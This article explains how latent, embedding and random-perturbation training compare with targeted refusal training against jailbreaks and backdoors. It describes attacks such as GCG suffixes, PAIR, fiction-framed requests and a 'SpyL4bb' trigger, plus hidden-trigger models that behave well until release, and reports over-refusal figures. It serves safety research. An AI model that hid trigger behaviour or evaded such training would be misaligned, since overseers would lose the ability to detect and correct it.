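# Can generic perturbation robustness substitute for training against specific harmful behaviours?

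## What separates generic robustness from training against a specific harm?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next word across very large collections of text. Some of that text is abusive or dangerous, and a model trained only this way will continue a request for bomb-making instructions much as it would any other request. Developers therefore train the model further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. However, rewording a refused request or adding a string of odd characters to the end often gets the model to answer it.

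Developers can make good behaviour more robust in two broad ways. Targeted training uses examples of the harm they want to prevent: harmful requests, harmful answers, or known attacks. Generic perturbation training uses no such examples. It disturbs the model's input or internal state and trains the model to behave as it would have without the disturbance. The generic approach is appealing because nobody can list every harm or attack in advance. But the procedure doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad, so it preserves whatever the model already does.

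### Basic terms

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines fine-tuning as training a model on additional data after its initial training, to fit it to a task or make it more useful in general. In refusal fine-tuning, for example, a developer takes several thousand requests for weapons instructions, pairs each with a polite refusal, and trains the model on these pairs until it produces such refusals itself.

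Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) and update it at every layer. Researchers call these lists the residual stream. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, the list for the word "bomb" in a prompt has 4,096 numbers at each layer. A perturbation is a deliberate change, usually limited in size, to the text, the activations, the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network) or the model's weights.

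A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that refuses a direct request for help building a bomb, then complies when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one. Sycophancy is a related but milder failure in which the model agrees with a mistaken opinion the user mentions.

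A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied five models with backdoors, one of which gave harmful help when the prompt contained the string "SpyL4bb". A developer who does not know the trigger has no obvious example to train on.

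The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as having obtained harmful behaviour. The judge may be a person, a search for stock refusal phrases or another language model, and the choice can greatly change the rate. Sheshadri and colleagues reported results for the same attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat under two automatic judges. For greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of characters to append to the request, one judge gave a success rate of 17% and the other 42%. For GCG combined with a prompt full of sample exchanges in which an assistant complies, the rates were 21% and 95%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such rates support a claim about relative safety only when the quantities they estimate are comparable and the estimates are valid, and that many published comparisons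 fail one of these conditions. A rate of 5% in one paper and 10% in another is therefore weak evidence of a difference in safety, and comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, especially ones that resemble harmful requests, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Evaluations have to report it alongside the attack success rate, because a model that refuses everything is immune to every jailbreak. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied DirectRefusal, a standard form of refusal training, to the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B. Harmful responses on the HarmBench test fell from 68% to 44%, but refusals of harmless prompts on another test, XSTest, rose from 5% to 84%.

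### Adversarial training

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. An algorithm called the adversary searches for the input change that most damages the current model's behaviour, and the training procedure then updates the model to behave well despite that change. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the usual form for language models, in which the adversary finds a version of a harmful request that the model fails to refuse, and the update trains the model to respond to that version with a prescribed refusal. Searching over text takes a lot of computation because the adversary has to try a great many wordings.

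Activations are easier to attack because they are numbers that can change by small amounts, so an adversary can calculate which small change does most harm. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the adversary perturbs the activations and the model learns to behave well anyway. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, hypothesise that a failure may be hard to find by trying inputs but comparatively easy to provoke by perturbing activations, so a model trained to withstand these perturbations will also withstand inputs that nobody thought to try. They say they do not expect real attackers to have access to the activations. In his talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) compared this training to the safety factor in construction, where engineers may design a building for five times the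 maximum load they expect it to carry.

Perturbation training doesn't require an adversary. Casper and colleagues also trained models under random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones, to see how much the adversarial search contributed. A related technique, NEFTune, adds random noise to the embeddings during ordinary instruction fine-tuning, though *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) describes NEFTune's purpose as improving instruction following rather than safety. SmoothLLM, a jailbreak defence that the same paper lists, randomly changes characters in the prompt while the model is in use, without training the model.

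### Ranking methods by harm information

Many methods fall between training on pure noise and training on a library of known attacks, and their names don't reliably indicate what data they use. It is more useful to rank them by harm information, meaning any information about harm that someone has supplied to the training procedure.

| Rung | Harm information | Example | What the training uses |
|---|---|---|---|
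| 1 | None | NEFTune | Ordinary instructions and answers, with random noise on the embeddings |
| 2 | Harmful requests only | ThinkSafe, from Lee and colleagues | Harmful requests; the model writes its own refusals |
| 3 | Harmful requests with desired refusals | DirectRefusal | Harmful requests, each with a prescribed refusal |
| 4 | Harmful answers as well | Targeted LAT, from Sheshadri and colleagues | A request, a refusal and a harmful answer towards which the adversary pushes the model |
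| 5 | Known attack texts | R2D2 | Harmful requests with GCG strings, which the method generates during training |

The boundaries between rungs are rough. Lee and colleagues don't need anyone to write refusals, but they precede each harmful request with an instruction saying that it is harmful and that the model should refuse, and a separate safety classifier then discards unsafe answers. Their method belongs on the second rung but also draws on higher ones. A method can also skip a rung. Consistency training against jailbreaks, which trains a model to treat an altered prompt as it treats the plain one, uses attack texts but no prescribed refusals.

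The word "untargeted" describes only the adversary's aim, though many readers take it to mean "label-free". An untargeted adversary pushes the model away from the desired answer in any direction, while a targeted one pushes it towards a specified harmful answer. In both cases, somebody has to supply the desired answer. When researchers use untargeted LAT against jailbreaks, the training data contain harmful requests paired with refusals as the desired answers.

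Sheshadri and colleagues compared an untargeted adversary, which worked only to stop the model from refusing, with a targeted one, which also worked to make it comply. One model generated harmful requests, a second wrote refusals, and a third, which its makers had tuned for helpfulness, wrote harmful answers. Both versions used the requests and refusals, and in both the underlying refusal training also used the harmful answers as examples to move away from. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of using harmful answers to steer the adversary, but it cannot show how a model fares when training includes no harm information.

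The earlier experiments by Casper and colleagues come closer to generic robustness training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, with eight backdoors mixed in, and then tried to remove the undesirable behaviour and the backdoors by training on 10,000 desirable examples under perturbation. This last stage used neither the undesirable examples nor the backdoor triggers. But someone had already sorted the desirable examples from the undesirable ones, and that sorting is information about harm. Untargeted LAT on ordinary text, with the actual next word as the desired answer, would need no such information.

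Adversarial training that perturbs embeddings, commonly called *continuous adversarial training*, still uses labels for harmful behaviour. For example, the experiments in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) use safety data from the training set of HarmBench, a collection of harmful behaviours.

### Harm information from earlier training

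Most tests start from models that already had safety training, so a method's own data are only part of the training that shapes the results. Before Sheshadri and colleagues applied their method, direct harmful requests succeeded 0% of the time against Llama-2-7B-chat and about 9% of the time against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Akhondzadeh and colleagues explicitly rely on this earlier safety training. They give a frozen copy of the model the plain request, which it normally refuses, and train the copy under attack to match its behaviour. They leave out any request that the frozen copy would answer.

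Suppose someone takes a safety-trained model, adds only noise to its training, and finds that fewer jailbreaks work. This would show that perturbation training can extend refusal to new inputs, but not that a model can learn to refuse without examples of what to refuse, since this model already learned from the developer's earlier examples. Only a test on a model with no safety training could settle that.

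Stability and safety are in any case different quantities. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, gives a formal link between them for systems that return one of a fixed set of verdicts. Let *R* be the expected probability that the system keeps its verdict under a small change to the input, and *V* its vulnerability to attack. For attacks that stay within such small changes, Maloyan proves that

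*V* ≤ 1 − *R*.

If the verdict survives 95% of small changes, vulnerability to such changes is at most 5%. For attacks that make larger changes, such as a jailbreak that recasts a request as a short story, the thesis offers an empirical model instead of a bound. *R* also does not measure whether the original verdict was good, so a model that gives bomb instructions to everyone who asks, under every perturbation, counts as perfectly stable.

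### Three meanings of "substitute"

The most ambitious meaning of "substitute" is full replacement, where developers train under perturbations alone, with no harmful requests, refusals or attacks at any stage, and get a model as safe as targeted training would have made it. Few experiments can test this, because the models they usually start from have already had substantial safety training.

A more modest aim is to reduce the number or detail of the examples that targeted training needs. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that simply mixing pairs of harmful queries and safe responses into the training data typically requires many such pairs. Some of the detail looks unnecessary. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens.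 The defence rejected 96.58% of attacks on average after training on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG strings, and 96.44% after training on the plain requests alone. Over-refusal was 10.08% with the attack texts and 10.32% without them, so they added almost nothing. However, this is not perturbation training, and it still needed the harmful requests. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, go further and combine LAT with 66 statements about personality traits, whereas earlier latent methods used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples.

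"Substitute" can also mean covering the failures that targeted examples miss. Here developers keep their targeted training and add perturbations to address the gap Casper and colleagues describe between the failures developers identify before release and those that appear afterwards. This gap is easy to overlook because, according to *CHASE* (2026), work on adversarial training typically trains and tests on the same family of attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues tested R2D2, which trains on GCG strings, against a wider range of attacks. It cut GCG's success against Llama-2-7B-chat from 17% to 0.7%. The protection was weaker against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, where success fell from 18% to 6.5%. To test whether perturbations fill such a gap, an experiment has to compare targeted training alone with targeted training plus perturbations, on attacks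 that neither version has met. An improvement would be useful even if developers still needed every harmful example.

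## How do the two kinds of training work?

Generic perturbation training and targeted training both adjust a model's weights to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's behaviour is from what the developer wants. For text, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives a desired answer. If the desired answer is a refusal, the loss is 0 when the model gives it probability 1 and about 1.31 when the model gives it probability 0.27. The methods differ mainly in how they disturb the model before measuring the loss, and in where the desired answer comes from.

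### A network in two parts

Casper and colleagues describe perturbed activations by dividing a network at some layer into two functions. The first, *f*, covers everything up to that layer and turns a text *x* into activations *f*(*x*). The second, *g*, covers the remaining layers and turns activations into output probabilities. The model normally computes *g*(*f*(*x*)). Adding a perturbation δ to the activations changes this to *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ) without changing the text.

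A small made-up model helps to compare the methods. Suppose a harmful request produces two activations, (1, 0), and an adversary can change the second to any value *d* between −1 and 1. The function *g* gives a score to each of three responses: 2 for a refusal, 2*d* for harmful compliance and −3*d* for gibberish. To turn these scores into probabilities, *g* raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, as language models do. With no perturbation (*d* = 0), the scores are 2, 0 and 0, so the probability of refusal is *e*² / (*e*² + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.79.

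| *d* | Refusal | Harmful compliance | Gibberish | Refusal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.73 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| +1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.70 |

The scores are invented to make the differences between methods easy to see. They are an illustration and not evidence about real models.

### Untargeted latent adversarial training

Untargeted LAT takes a set of inputs *x*, each with a desired answer *y*, and solves the following problem, where θ stands for all the model's weights and *L* for the loss:

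min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*) ]

The part in square brackets describes the adversary, which looks for the perturbation that raises the loss on the desired answer the most for each example. The outer part describes the developer, who looks for weights that keep the total loss low despite these perturbations. The symbol ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, usually its ordinary length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and ε is the largest size allowed. Without this limit, the adversary could overwrite the activations completely, and the model would have no way to tell what the user had asked.

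Neither problem has an exact solution for a real network, so Casper and colleagues solve the inner one with projected gradient descent. It works as follows:

1. Start with a perturbation δ at or near zero.
2. Run the model from the split onwards and calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to δ raises the loss fastest.
3. Move δ a short step in that direction.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. This is the projection.
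5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then hold δ still and update the weights to lower the loss.

In the toy model, the refusal loss is log(*e*² + *e*^(2*d*) + *e*^(−3*d*)) − 2. At *d* = 0 it rises as *d* falls, so an adversary taking steps of 0.5 moves to −0.5 and then to −1, where the size limit stops it. The refusal loss at −1 is the largest in the table, but the model there mostly produces gibberish, and the probability that it helps with the harmful request has fallen from 0.11 to 0.005. The loss is lowest near *d* = 0.08, so a search that starts above that value climbs to +1 instead, where the model complies half the time.

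Suppose the developer now updates the weights of *g* to make refusal more likely at *d* = −1. Each update changes the weights by a multiple of the activations there, (1, −1). These are at right angles to the activations at *d* = +1, (1, 1), so the scores at *d* = +1 don't change. With a learning rate of 0.1, four updates bring the refusal loss at *d* = −1 down from 1.32 to 0.69. At that point *d* = +1 becomes the worse case, so an untargeted adversary that always finds the worst case turns to harmful compliance on the fifth update, after four updates against a harmless failure. A real network has many more ways to fail harmlessly. But its layers are nonlinear and share weights, so training against gibberish could also improve or worsen how it responds elsewhere.

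The method leaves several choices to the developer. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and chose a fairly early one, the fourth of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. They got better results from perturbing the residual stream than from perturbing the queries, keys and values that attention heads use. They also clipped the perturbed activations to the range found naturally in the same batch of examples, to keep the adversary from pushing the model into states that no text produces. Measuring the perturbation's size relative to each activation's spread made no clear difference. They warn that the results depend on the choice of layer and that there is no principled way to choose ε.

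### Random perturbation as a control

For comparison, Casper and colleagues skipped steps 2 to 4 and used a random perturbation δ of the same size. If LAT does better than this, the improvement must come from the search for a damaging direction.

The toy model is misleading about random noise because it has only one number to perturb. A random perturbation of size 1 is either −1 or +1, so noise would cause the harmful failure half the time, more often than the untargeted adversary does at first. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction. Its typical component along that direction is 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its length. Setting *d* to 1/64 in the toy model changes the probability of refusal by about a tenth of a percentage point. Noise therefore has to be much larger than a well-aimed perturbation to have the same effect.

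### Virtual adversarial training

Untargeted LAT still needs someone to supply the desired answer *y*. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed this requirement for image classifiers by using the model's own current output in place of the label. Their method penalises the model when a small perturbation *r* changes its output distribution *p*:

penalty(*x*) = max over ‖*r*‖ ≤ ε of KL( *p*(· | *x*) ‖ *p*(· | *x* + *r*) )

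KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all possible outputs, where *p* is the probability without the perturbation and *q* the probability with it. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Training treats the unperturbed output as fixed and moves the perturbed output towards it. The penalty needs no labels, so training can apply it to unlabelled examples, while an ordinary loss on the labelled ones teaches the model the task.

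A gradient search for the worst *r* cannot start at *r* = 0, because the two distributions are identical there, so the divergence is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. Miyato and colleagues instead take a tiny step in a random direction, calculate the gradient at that point, and scale it to length ε. Repeating this brings the perturbation closer to the direction in which the divergence curves upwards most steeply, though they found one round to be enough. The procedure takes at most about three times as much computation as standard training. Leaving out the gradient step gives what they call *random perturbation training*, which smooths the model equally in all directions. In a test on handwritten digits with 100 labelled examples, the random version had an error rate of 6.81% and the adversarial version 1.36%.

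In the toy model, the divergence from the unperturbed output is 0.97 at *d* = −1 and 0.56 at *d* = +1, so an exact search would again select gibberish. The faster approximation uses only the curvature around zero, which is the same in both directions, so its random starting point determines which direction it selects.

A second, hypothetical model has never had safety training. Its score for compliance is fixed at 2 and its score for refusal is 2*d*, with everything else as before. Every divergence is the same as in the first model, because the calculation doesn't use the meaning of the outputs. The penalty would therefore train this model to keep complying under perturbation, just as it trains the first to keep refusing.

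Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) applied this penalty to fine-tuning language models in *SMART*. They perturb a sentence's embeddings and add the divergences between the perturbed and unperturbed outputs in both directions. To find the perturbation, they start from slight random noise, take a gradient step and project the result back within the limit. A second penalty discourages large changes in the model's outputs from one version to the next. They aimed to stop large models from overfitting small datasets in tasks such as classifying sentences, and they used no information about harm in training. Developers could apply the same penalty to a chat model by comparing its perturbed and unperturbed next-token probabilities throughout an answer.

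### Refusal fine-tuning

Refusal fine-tuning involves no adversary. In its fuller form, each training example has a harmful request *x*, a safe answer *c* and a harmful answer *r*, and the loss has two terms:

toward = −log *P*(*c* | *x*)

away = −log(1 − *P*(*r* | *x*))

The toward term falls as the safe answer becomes more likely, and the away term falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. In the unperturbed toy model, the toward term is 0.24 and the away term is 0.11. Probability given to gibberish raises the toward term as much as probability given to harmful compliance, because both take probability from refusal. The away term depends only on the probability of compliance, so this term is where the harmful answer adds information. Simple refusal fine-tuning omits the away term, so it needs no harmful answers.

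A model that refuses every request does very well on both terms, so developers add a third term that trains the model to answer ordinary requests helpfully.

The exact form of the away term can matter a great deal. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, minimise log *P*(*r* | *x*) instead. This quantity falls without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely, so training could go on suppressing an answer that the model would almost never give. They add cut-offs to prevent this. When they tried −log(1 − *P*) in their method, they could not get a model that was both robust and reasonably useful. But Sheshadri and colleagues used that form successfully in their method, so the better choice seems to depend on the rest of the procedure.

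### Training on optimised attack texts

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, which applies the toward and away terms to requests altered by the GCG attack. GCG searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin a specified harmful answer. R2D2 trains the model to give a fixed refusal to the altered request and lowers the probability of the harmful answer. A third loss on ordinary conversations preserves the model's usefulness.

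The difficulty is computing time, since a single GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. R2D2 reduces this time by keeping a pool of 180 attack texts throughout training. For each update, it draws eight of them, improves each with five more steps of search against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The 4,000 attack texts used over 500 updates would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours to optimise from scratch, but the whole run took 128 processor-hours.

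The published R2D2 model started from the base version of Mistral 7B, which had not been through chat training. A developer's earlier safety training therefore contributes much less to R2D2's refusals than to the refusals seen when methods are tested on Llama-2-7B-chat.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues keep the losses of R2D2 but attack the embeddings instead of the text. Here *f* is the table that turns tokens into embeddings, and *g* is the rest of the network. The adversary may move the embedding of each token in the prompt by up to ε, which they set between 5% and 10% of the average size of the model's embeddings. It takes ten gradient steps, and each step moves every number in those embeddings up or down by a fixed amount, in whichever direction makes the harmful answer more likely. The altered embeddings needn't correspond to any real word.

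The training then makes a safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely under the altered embeddings. The safe answer is always "Sorry, I can't do that." Xhonneux and colleagues call this method CAT and add a loss on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. A second version, CAPO, omits those conversations. It measures how much more likely the safe answer has become, and how much less likely the harmful one, relative to a copy of the model from before training. The loss targets a set gap between the two changes rather than the largest possible gap, which discourages the model from refusing everything. The copy receives the request without the attack because attacking both models made training unstable.

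This adversary is targeted because it aims at a particular harmful answer. Xhonneux and colleagues note that an untargeted adversary could instead try to make the safe answer less likely, but they left that for later work. An untargeted version of CAT would still use harmful answers in its away term.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which builds on CAT by adding some text attacks to the embedding attacks, at a similar running time. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* examines why CAT's training on embeddings should protect against text attacks. It analyses a much simpler network, with linear attention and a linear embedding layer, that learns a task from examples in its prompt. Training perturbs the embeddings, while the test attack alters the last few examples,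 which stand in for the string at the end of a jailbreak prompt.

### Targeted latent adversarial training

Targeted LAT moves the attack to deeper layers. Sheshadri and colleagues give the adversary a loss of its own, which the adversary tries to lower:

attack = −log *P*(*r* | *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ)) − log(1 − *P*(*c* | *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ)))

The first term rewards the adversary for making the harmful answer *r* likely and the second for making the safe answer *c* unlikely. Without the first term, the adversary is untargeted. Once it has found δ, the developer updates the model with the same two answers exchanged:

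defence = −log *P*(*c* | *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ)) − log(1 − *P*(*r* | *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ)))

These are the toward and away terms of refusal fine-tuning, measured while the adversary's perturbation is in place. The total loss adds a benign term, which Sheshadri and colleagues always calculate on ordinary requests without perturbation. This term was the usual loss on sample answers for Llama-2-7B-chat, and the KL divergence between the trained model and a frozen copy of the original for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Virtual adversarial training also uses KL divergence, but here it keeps the model's ordinary answers close to what they were before training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the KL term generally worked better than the loss on sample answers, and suggest that it helps when those answers are worse than what the model could write itself.

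In the toy model, the attack loss is 5.63 at *d* = −1, 3.79 at *d* = 0 and 1.39 at *d* = +1. The targeted adversary therefore chooses *d* = +1, where refusal and harmful compliance each have a probability of about 0.50. Refusal would be much less likely at *d* = −1, but the adversary does not choose it because gibberish does not help produce the harmful answer. If the developer uses only the toward term and the same learning rate as before, four updates at *d* = +1 reduce the probability of compliance there from 0.50 to 0.33. The first four updates against the untargeted adversary left the probability of compliance at *d* = +1 at 0.50.

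The advantage depends on the developer having chosen the right target. If the toy model had a fourth response that was also harmful but did not appear in any training data, the targeted adversary would not search for it. An untargeted adversary might find it if that response reduced refusal more than gibberish did.

In their jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues attack the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate size limit for each layer. The adversary chooses all four perturbations together. It may change the activations only at the prompt tokens, because the attack and the defence calculate their losses on different answers. The full method combines these perturbations with the embedding attacks of Xhonneux and colleagues.

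### Removing the refusal feature

An adversary also doesn't need to search if the developer already knows which direction to attack. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, calculate such a direction. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the last-token activations over each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is the refusal feature, which strongly influences whether the model refuses.

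Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests while removing this feature from their activations, with some fixed probability, at every layer, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. Since the activations change as the model learns, ReFAT recalculates the feature every four updates from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It also trains on helpful answers to harmless requests, whose activations it leaves unchanged. For each forward and backward pass in ordinary fine-tuning, ReFAT needs about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, while CAT and targeted LAT need 11 of each because of their ten search steps.

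Suppose harmless requests in the toy model produce the activations (0, 0). The refusal feature is then (1, 0), and removing it from the harmful request leaves (0, 0). All three responses then score 0, so each has a probability of one third. Nothing else in the toy model's activations indicates that the request is harmful, so training could only teach it to treat harmful and harmless requests alike. Real models have other activations that carry some of the same information, and ReFAT works by making the model rely on them.

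Yu and colleagues argue that removing the feature is close to the worst perturbation a search could find. To test this, they compared the feature with 99 random directions of the same length and ranked all 100 by how far each shifted the model from refusal towards compliance. Features from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging. But random directions are a weak comparison in a space of thousands of dimensions, for the reason given above. Comparing the feature with perturbations found by gradient search would have been a harder test.

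ReFAT uses harmful requests and refusals but no harmful answers. Its adversary always attacks the model's recognition of harm, so it is more specific than an untargeted adversary, but it doesn't aim for any particular answer. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses ReFAT and targeted LAT in one formula, where they differ only in how they obtain the perturbation. It also proposes an adversary that learns several different directions at once.

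### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers train on harmful answers, without an adversary and without teaching the model a particular refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reason that many prompts can lead to a harmful answer, but the activations behind the answer are much the same whichever prompt produced it. If training makes those activations unusable, the attacker's choice of prompt shouldn't matter.

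Their procedure keeps a frozen copy of the original model and runs both versions on the same text. On harmful text, the *rerouting loss* is the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations, cut off at zero:

rerouting = max(0, *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖))

Here *a* holds the activations of the original model and *b* those of the model in training. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, at which point the loss is also 0. On harmless text, a *retain loss* keeps the two sets of activations close together by penalising the distance between them. The weight on the rerouting loss starts high and gradually falls, while the weight on the retain loss rises from near zero until the two are equal.

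When the model already refuses well, Zou and colleagues delete the requests from the harmful text and keep only the harmful answers. If the text included the request, the activations might be those of a model about to refuse, and rerouting them would damage the refusal. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they also add refusals to the text on which the model should stay the same.

In the toy model, the activations behind harmful compliance are (1, 1). The rerouting loss falls to zero if training moves them to (1, −1), which is at right angles to the original and gives gibberish a probability of 0.73. Gibberish, the failure that diverted the untargeted adversary, therefore satisfies the circuit-breaker loss. Zou and colleagues accept this, and say they aim to redirect harmful activations towards either incoherent text or a refusal. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba,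 Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) applied circuit breakers to four language models and found that the rated fluency of responses to harmful requests fell close to zero for three of them.

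## Can perturbation training fix failures it was never shown?

A developer who doesn't know how a model will fail can still train it to behave well while its activations are perturbed. Whether this prevents the unknown failure depends on how closely the perturbations resemble the changes the real trigger would cause inside the model. People writing about advanced AI systems gave reasons to expect a resemblance some years before anyone tried the method on a chatbot. Casper and colleagues thank Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for the posts that set out the idea.

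### Why searching inputs is not enough

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) considers a model that performs well in training but behaves unacceptably on some input after release. The post uses Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour, which allows honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest. Developers can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, and requiring this shouldn't make a hard problem much harder.

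Ordinary testing gives weak assurance about rare failures even when there is no hidden trigger. Hubinger supposes that a model behaves acceptably with some fixed but unknown probability *p* at each step, and that every value of *p* is equally likely at the outset. If the model then behaves acceptably in all *n* training steps, Bayes' rule weights each value of *p* in proportion to *p*ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure in the next *m* steps is

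1 − (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

After a million acceptable steps, the chance of a failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and 50% over the next million. Hubinger acknowledges that the starting assumption is conservative. But the calculation also assumes that inputs after release come from the same distribution as those in training, and a model with a hidden trigger can behave perfectly in training and badly after release.

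Christiano's example of such a trigger is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose factors nobody has found. A model could behave well except when its input contains the factors. The model can check them with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to write such an input. The same difficulty arises with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. Hubinger also mentions the date, which a model could use to guess whether its training is over. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that once catastrophic behaviour is rare enough, the people or programs searching for it may not have the computing power to find even one input that causes it.

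Christiano proposed making the adversary's task easier by letting it describe a dangerous input rather than write one, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a *pseudo-input*. The adversary must be able to easily find a pseudo-input that makes the model misbehave if any exist, and a good model must be able to behave well on all of them without much difficulty. This rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which every model fails on by definition. Hubinger prefers to weight each description by how likely it is to come up after release. Somebody still has to work out what the model would do given only a description, and Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance of working without much better tools for understanding a model's internals.

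### From descriptions to activations

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) replaces the description with a direct change to the activations. The post calls the model the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. If the Agent misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, something inside it must act as a switch when they appear. The Surgeon can find and flip that switch without having the factors, and nobody has to understand what the switch represents.

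This makes the adversary so powerful that Jermyn spends much of the post on restricting it. If the goal is a model that never writes the word "kill", a Surgeon with access to the final layer can always win by pushing the activations towards that word. Jermyn therefore suggests keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in any other layer, and limiting the size of each change. Developers could work out the exact limits through experiments on small models, then relax them as the Agent improves.

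Failures should be easier to search for in a model's activations than in its inputs. Casper and colleagues argue that there are far more possible inputs than features that matter for a task, and that a network represents those features in an increasingly compressed and abstract form from layer to layer. Many different inputs may lead to the same failure through similar activations, and an adversary working on the activations doesn't have to find an input that would produce them.

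Suppose an unknown input *x*\* triggers a failure, and *x* is an ordinary training input. Perturbation training can expose the failure only if some δ of length at most ε makes *g* fail on *f*(*x*) + δ in the same way as on *f*(*x*\*), and the gradient search finds that δ. To fix the failure, the weight update that corrects the behaviour at *f*(*x*) + δ must also correct it at *f*(*x*\*), which may be some distance away. The argument makes each condition plausible but doesn't guarantee any of them.

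### Where the argument can fail

Many activation states do not correspond to any text, but an adversary that perturbs activations directly can still reach them. Casper and colleagues count this as a strength, because the adversary may also reach states that only an unforeseen input would produce. If a model behaved well in every state it could enter, it would behave well on every input. However, training covers only a small sample of states near the training examples. Some of the failures it corrects there could never happen in use, and correcting them takes up training that might have gone to real failures.

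Distance between activations is a poor guide to which states matter. A limit on the change to each pixel in an image has a fairly clear meaning, because all pixels use the same scale and a person can see whether the picture still looks the same. Activations have different ranges, and two changes of equal length can have very different effects on the output. Hubinger's scheme weights situations by how likely they are, whereas a limit on length gives every direction equal weight. The limit may therefore exclude the one large change that a common trigger would cause, while allowing many small changes that no text would cause.

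A commenter on Jermyn's post used the RSA-2048 case to show how a limited adversary could miss the failure. Suppose one activation is very large when the factors are present and very small otherwise. If the Surgeon may change each activation only slightly, it can't make this one large directly. It would have to find small changes to the many earlier activations that feed into this one, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones. A limit on the length of δ works this way.

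Even an adversary allowed large enough perturbations may have no gradient to follow towards the failure. In an invented network, suppose the switch has the value 0 on ordinary text and 20 when the trigger is present, and later layers add max(0, *s* − 10) to the score for a harmful response, where *s* is the value of the switch. An adversary with a limit of 5 cannot cause the failure. One with a limit of 15 can, but at *s* = 0 a small increase in *s* changes nothing, so the gradient with respect to *s* is zero and the search moves in some other direction. Real networks are usually less abrupt. Still, several readers of Jermyn's post asked whether bad behaviour varies continuously with the activations, and Jermyn agreed that the method assumes something like this.

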